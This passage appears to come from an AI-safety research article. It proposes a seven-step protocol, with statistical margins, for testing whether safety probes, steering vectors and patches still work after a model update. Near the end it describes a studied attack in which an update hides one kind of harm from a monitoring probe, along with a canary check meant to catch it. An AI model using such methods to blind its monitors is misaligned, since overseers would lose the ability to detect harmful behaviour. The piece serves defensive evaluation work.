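|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, but possibly no change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average is misleading for two of the three judges. The new Gemma was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, but it still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the new Mistral could tell good work from bad as well as the old one, so a judge that works for one kind of text may fail on another.

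Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each problem. If all the scores have shifted together, the developer can recalibrate them, much as an operator resets a probe's threshold. If the order has changed, the developer should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If the judge no longer distinguishes good from bad, the developer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose diagnosing the problem with a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of texts. They settled on the check's cut-offs after seeing much of their data, but it also gave plausible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models.

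These judges scored research proposals, so the shifts may differ in size for safety tests. But even a small shift could hide a loss. Suppose the old judge marks 10% of the source model's answers as harmful, while the new judge marks 7% of the source model's answers and 8% of the successor's as harmful. Comparing the old judge's 10% with the new judge's 8% would suggest an improvement, but the successor is slightly worse by the new judge's standard.

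A developer should therefore save the source model's answers and score them again whenever the judge changes. This is especially important when the judge is a commercial model, because its provider may withdraw the old version.

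## A proposed set of transfer tests

The seven-step protocol below is a new proposal for deciding whether to trust an intervention on a successor model. Nobody has tried it as a whole, though most of its steps have precedents in drug regulation or in experiments on updated models.

The steps all use the same invented example. A probe flags requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, and sends them to a second classifier. The developer then fine-tunes the model again, partly on examples of refusing dangerous biology questions, and wants to keep using the probe.

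### 1. Keep a file on the source model

The developer needs to save the following before the update:

- the source model, its settings and prompt format, and the intervention
- results for each prompt, with and without the intervention
- for a steering vector, the effect and side effects at several strengths
- for a probe, the threshold and the harmless prompts that set it
- every serious failure found so far
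- labelled prompts that nobody has used for development

Results for each prompt make paired tests possible and preserve details that a later question may depend on. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that an average can make situations look identical when they differ in ways that matter for the next use.

The dose-response curve shows how far the developer can raise a vector's strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the trade-off between a vector's effect and the distortion of the model's predictions, and cites several studies in which high strengths made models perform worse. For a probe, the file must contain the harmless prompts themselves, because the developer can't use their old scores to set a threshold on a new model.

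In the example, the probe at its threshold flags 50 of 5,000 harmless prompts and 225 of 300 harmful ones. The harmful prompts include 100 for each kind of harm.

### 2. Classify the update and the intervention

Next, the developer records what changed, including changes outside the weights. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists new tools, longer context windows and fine-tuning for a specific domain among the changes that can require new testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents change.

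An unchanged intervention may also need new evidence if it takes on a bigger role. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which covers safety models in drug discovery, lists "increased model authority" as one trigger for reassessment. A probe that used to send requests to a second classifier needs stricter tests if it starts blocking them itself.

Four things suggest that an intervention is sensitive to an update:

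- The update trained the model on the behaviour that the intervention monitors or changes.
- The prompt format changed.
- The intervention works only within a narrow range of strengths or thresholds.
- No other safeguard would catch a failure.

The example meets the first condition because the new training data include dangerous biology questions.

### 3. Choose how much to test

| Level | When to use it | What to run |
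|---|---|---|
| Spot check | Quantization, or a kind of update with a long record of harmless results | Stored harmless prompts, about 100 harmful prompts and all known failures |
| Bridging study | Further training of the same weights | Every test in the table of pass rules below |
| Full revalidation | New pretraining, a new architecture, or a successor trained against the probe | The same tests, new expert attacks and a new search for side effects |

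A spot check is not enough if any of the four warning signs is present. In a bridging study, these signs show which groups of prompts need the most attention. The example needs a bridging study with a separate test for biological weapons.

Every update needs these tests, because even compression can change how often a probe flags prompts. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study in which pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, lowered the share of prompts that a frozen probe flagged.

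A spot check can find only large problems. With 100 harmful prompts and 12% churn, a non-inferiority test needs a margin of about 9 points to reach 80% power. If the result looks worse than in earlier updates, the developer should move to a bridging study.

### 4. Declare the margins

Before testing the successor, the developer writes down the margin for each test, the number of prompts and what will happen after a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without a written rule, a team could accept a loss in a release it likes and reject the same loss in another.

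*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing a margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number. In the example, the second classifier can handle 15,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, so the probe's false-positive rate must stay below 1.5%. The developer also expects about 2,000 harmful requests a month and will accept at most 100 extra misses among them, so the margin for detection is 5 percentage points.

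With 12% churn, the sample-size formula gives 297 labelled harmful prompts for a non-inferiority test with 80% power. The developer uses the 300 in the file. Testing each kind of harm separately with a 5-point margin would take about 300 prompts of each kind, so the developer accepts a 10-point margin for those tests.

The tests must use the same target false-positive rate as the deployed probe. In Shire and Kim's study, 11 of 18 thresholds failed at a 1% target, but only six failed at 5%.

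### 5. Compare three conditions on the successor

The developer runs the successor without the intervention, with the carried intervention, and with a re-derived one. The run without any intervention is the baseline for measuring how much the intervention contributes. Comparing the carried and re-derived versions helps explain a poor result.

| Carried version | Re-derived version | Likely explanation |
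|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old intervention still fits |
| Weak | Works | The old direction, strength or threshold no longer fits |
| Weak | Weak | The method works less well on this successor, or there is little left to improve |
| Works | Weak | The rebuild went wrong, perhaps because of its training examples |

In the example, the developer first runs the 5,000 stored harmless prompts. The old threshold flagged 50 of them before the update and now flags 120, a ratio of 2.4. The new false-positive rate is 2.4%, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.1% to 2.8%, so it is clearly over the limit. If the developer had only a few hundred stored prompts, they would use the estimated-rate check instead.

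The developer raises the threshold until the probe flags 50 prompts again, and tests detection only after that, because raising the threshold also makes the probe miss more harmful prompts. Duan measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate before and after updates. For harmful requests, the median loss in detection was 10 points, although the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024. The detection figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate meant one or two false alarms.

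At the new threshold, the carried probe flags 222 of the 300 harmful prompts, compared with 225 on the source model. A re-derived probe flags 231. Without a probe, the successor gives harmful help on 60 of the 300 prompts. The carried probe flags 39 of those 60, and the re-derived probe flags 45.

The developer shouldn't pick whichever version passes, because each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated choosing among 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful. When they tested each at the 5% level and accepted any that passed, they released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% risk among the candidates cut this to 3.0%.

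The developer could test two candidates at the 2.5% level each, but this would require 377 prompts rather than 297. In the example, the developer instead names the carried probe as the only candidate before testing and uses the re-derived probe for diagnosis.

### 6. Decide what to do with the intervention

The developer can carry the intervention over unchanged, adjust its strength or threshold, re-derive it, or withdraw it. An adjusted or re-derived version has to pass the tests before release.

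The next table shows results for the carried probe at its new threshold and, in the second results column, for a re-derived probe that the developer tests later on fresh prompts. Brackets give the unfavourable end of the 90% interval, which must stay within the limit. All changes are in percentage points.

| Test | Limit | Carried probe | Re-derived probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 5,000 fresh harmless prompts | 1.5% | 1.1% (1.4%) | 1.0% (1.3%) |
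| Flags on 400 safe prompts that sound dangerous | Rise of 5 | +1.5 (+3.7) | +1.0 (+3.4) |
| Detection, all 300 harmful prompts | Fall of 5 | −1.0 (−4.1) | +0.7 (−2.3) |
| Detection, cyberattacks | Fall of 10 | +3 (−2.4) | +1 (−3.9) |
| Detection, fraud | Fall of 10 | 0 (−5.2) | 0 (−5.2) |
| Detection, biological weapons | Fall of 10 | −6 (−11.6) | +1 (−4.5) |

The carried probe passes the overall detection test but fails on biological weapons. It now misses nine biology prompts that it used to catch and catches three that it used to miss. Because only 12 results changed, the simple interval is approximate, and a real test should use an exact method chosen beforehand.

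The developer can't fix this by adding biology prompts until the carried probe passes. Zhang and colleagues treat any repair after a failed test as a new attempt, which needs new data or a sequential plan written in advance. In the example, the developer adds biology examples to the training set, re-derives the probe and sets a threshold on the stored harmless prompts. The new probe passes every test on fresh prompts. It also has to pass the tests for known failures and attacks, because the old results are for a different probe.

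If the re-derived probe had failed too, the developer could have kept the old model in service, as Zhang and colleagues do after any failed test, or released the successor with biology requests blocked. *Beyond survivorship bias* similarly allows a reassessment to expand, restrict, suspend or withdraw a safety model's approved use, and calls for a record of who made each decision.

### 7. Keep the original version as the reference

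At the next update, the developer compares the probe's detection count with the original 225 rather than the 222 or 231 on the current successor, because small losses could otherwise add up unnoticed.

The developer also reruns the tests on the source model whenever it tests a successor. If the old probe now catches 210 of the same 300 prompts, something in the test has changed, perhaps the software that formats prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that when the old version also fails under the current test setup, developers block the release until someone understands why.

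A developer can keep a reference without preserving its mistakes. If the original probe missed a kind of attack that a later version catches, the developer should add that attack to the known failures and require every future version to catch it.

### Tests and pass rules

The table lists suggested tests for a bridging study. The margins are starting points that a developer should adjust to the consequences of failure. A test with a margin passes only if the 90% interval lies entirely within that margin.

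| | Probe | Steering vector | Safety patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target behaviour** | False-positive rate below 1.5 times its target; detection falls by less than 5 points | Effect less than 5 points weaker than on the source model | Refusal of harmful requests falls by less than 5 points and stays above the unpatched successor's |
| **Side effects** | Flags on safe prompts that sound dangerous rise by less than 5 points | Needless refusals rise by less than 5 points and ordinary accuracy falls by less than 2, compared with no steering | Same limits, compared with no patch |
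| **Important subgroups** | Detection falls by less than 10 points for each kind of harm and main language | Effect less than 10 points weaker in each group | Refusal falls by less than 10 points in each group |
| **Rare failures** | Every known failure that an earlier version fixed stays fixed | Same, in five attempts at each | Same, repeated on a fine-tuned copy if customers can fine-tune the model |

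A better average score can hide losses in a subgroup. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons and treated 11 as serious enough to block a release. Some of the affected versions had improved overall.

The intervention has to pass in every subgroup, so the developer doesn't need a stricter significance level to account for testing several. If detection of one kind of harm has fallen beyond its margin, the test for that harm has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the full set does too. But requiring every test to pass makes the developer more likely to reject a good intervention. With 100 prompts for each of three kinds of harm and no real change, each test has about an 89% chance of passing, and all three have about a 71% chance of passing together. Using 116 prompts for each kind would raise that joint chance to 80%.

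For rare failures, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes permanently keeping test cases based on past failures in the test set. A new version must pass each safety case in all of three to five attempts. This is a sensible minimum, but if a failure recurs in 5% of attempts, five attempts have a 77% chance of missing it. Cases that could cause severe harm therefore need many more attempts.

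### A steering vector that needs a higher strength

Suppose another developer uses a steering vector to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. At strength 4, the vector raised the source model's refusal rate from 70% to 90%. The successor refuses 74% without steering and 86% with the carried vector at the same strength. The effect has fallen from 20 points to 12, below the 15-point minimum the developer set in advance.

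The successor's activations are 50% longer, so strength 6 is a reasonable guess. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) found a similar need to adjust strength when carrying safety vectors from language models to image generators. Without the adjustment, the mapped vectors still reduced unsafe images, but less strongly and less consistently.

The developer tries several strengths on development prompts:

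| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 4% | 81% |
| 4 | 86% | 5% | 81% |
| 5 | 88% | 6% | 81% |
| 6 | 93% | 7% | 80% |
| 8 | 95% | 15% | 74% |

Strength 6 restores most of the old effect, while strength 8 adds little more and does much more harm. At strength 6, the carried vector adds 19 points, and a re-derived vector scaled to the same length adds 20. The old direction therefore still works, and the main problem was its strength.

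The developer then tests strength 6 on fresh prompts. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, steering turns 205 harmful answers into refusals and 15 refusals into harmful answers, for a net effect of 19 percentage points. The lower end of the 90% interval is 16.8, so the vector passes. Between two unsteered runs, 12 refusals also turn into harmful answers, so there is little sign that steering itself makes some prompts worse.

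On 1,000 safe requests, needless refusals rise by 3.2 points, and the interval extends to a rise of 4.3. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary questions falls by 0.4 points, and the interval extends to a fall of 1.7. Both results are within the limits. The developer still has to check the main languages, each kind of harm and the known failures at strength 6 before releasing the successor with the vector.

If the effect had returned only at strength 8, the vector would have failed on side effects, and the developer would have had to re-derive it, try another layer or withdraw it.

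### Published proposals for revalidation

Duan's maintenance process is probably the closest published proposal for probes. The developer retests probes by default after fine-tuning, starting with those that Duan's predictor ranks as most at risk. If a probe fails, the developer tries repairs in order of increasing effort: realignment, recalibrated scores, a new classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. This order is useful, but the process uses AUROC to detect failure, so the threshold needs a separate check.

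Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold after every update and setting a new threshold if the rate has changed. The protocol above adds a detection test with a declared margin.

Zhang and colleagues offer the most complete statistical procedure. The developer keeps the old model, sets a margin for each group of test cases, chooses a candidate on development data and tests it on separate data. They designed the procedure for whole models rather than interventions, so it doesn't compare a carried intervention with a re-derived one. Their evidence comes mostly from simulations and small networks that read handwritten digits.

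Singh proposes a five-part reporting standard for compressed models. Developers should declare a margin, run a paired equivalence test, report churn alongside the net change, compare their sample size with the size needed, and release the results for every item. The standard would also make most claims about updated interventions easier to check. It doesn't cover what to do when a test fails.

Other proposals concern the wider argument that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives templates for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One template, for arguing that a system remains safe after an update, combines change control, comparison with the previous version, and monitoring against preset limits.

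However, the comparison in *A Structured Approach* requires only "no statistically significant degradation". Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a model has really lost 20 points, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10, it would be released 56% of the time under such a rule and less than 0.1% of the time under a non-inferiority test. *A Structured Approach* already uses a non-inferiority margin in another template, so it could easily use one for updates too.

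The same paper reviewed 112 studies and found that claims of being "no worse" than a baseline often lacked numerical thresholds. At most 10% of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a broader process in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The transfer tests could supply evidence for this process, but the process doesn't set a margin for a new model version.

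Developers' commitments can be vague about when to reassess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This lets developers respond to problems after release, but a frozen probe needs to be tested before the new model version reaches users.

### Are the margins arbitrary?

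Small changes in a threshold can greatly affect how many faulty candidates a test blocks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a system that screens upgrades to AI components. Loosening all its thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty candidates it blocked from 75% to 37.5%, while tightening them by 10% raised the share to 100%. The rate of unsafe activations stayed at zero in all three settings, so the thresholds mattered more for screening than for the final safety result.

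Margins in medical trials also depend on judgment. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with the one in CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT's margin was 8 percentage points. The main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial would also have passed with a margin of 4.

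Developers should therefore publish the interval as well as the verdict. In the probe example, the overall fall in detection could be as large as 4.1 points. A reader who would accept a fall of at most 3 points can see that the carried probe fails by that standard.

The margin must also be smaller than the probe's benefit. Without a probe, the successor gives harmful help on 60 of 300 prompts. The carried probe flags 39 of those, or 13% of the full set, so with a margin of 13 points or more, a probe could pass after losing its entire benefit. Below that limit, the right margin depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses a 2-point margin and advises a smaller one when a wrong action is much worse than a human review.

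### Do the tests cost too much?

Small test sets can make it almost impossible to approve an update. Zhang and colleagues allowed their digit-reading networks to lose up to 3 points on each digit, but had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With so few images, their conservative formula gives an uncertainty of about 41 points, so every candidate failed, including some that were more accurate on average.

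Language-model developers can usually run more prompts. The two rounds of probe tests in the example use about 16,000 prompts, and the successor processes most of them without generating answers. Testing steering vectors and patches takes more work because the model must generate answers and a person or another model must judge them.

Measuring churn can let a developer use fewer prompts. If churn in the detection test were 5% instead of 12%, the developer would need 124 harmful prompts instead of 297. Singh found that churn varied widely between benchmarks and didn't simply follow their difficulty, so a developer should estimate it from similar updates and similar prompts. A larger loss than expected means more prompts are needed. If the true loss is 2 points, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 825 prompts for 80% power at 12% churn.

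Expert attacks and new labels will probably cost more than computing time. A developer can save them for sensitive interventions and major updates, but then has to limit its claims about everything else. For example, it should be less confident in a probe that has passed only a spot check than in one that has survived new attacks.

### Would passing create false confidence?

It could, especially if a developer turns a narrow result into a general claim. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where companies advertised tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

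The developer should therefore state exactly what passed. In the example, the re-derived probe lost less than 5 points of detection on one set of harmful prompts, at one threshold, on one successor. That doesn't mean the successor is safe, and the result applies only until the model changes again.

Attackers can also exploit gaps in the tests. Shire and Kim simulated an attack that used an update to hide one kind of harm from a probe. To detect it, they tried a *canary check* that used 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts for each of three kinds of harm. The check flagged all eight cases in which the attack had reduced detection by at least 10 points even with a new threshold. However, it often estimated the size of the loss poorly, and the researchers designed it after seeing the attack. It also works only for the kinds of harm its prompts cover.

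A developer should keep some test prompts secret and replace them regularly, or they may end up in the successor's training data and an attacker may learn to avoid them. The old prompts are still useful for comparing versions. After release, the developer needs to watch the alarm rate and investigate harmful requests that got through, since users will send requests the tests didn't cover.
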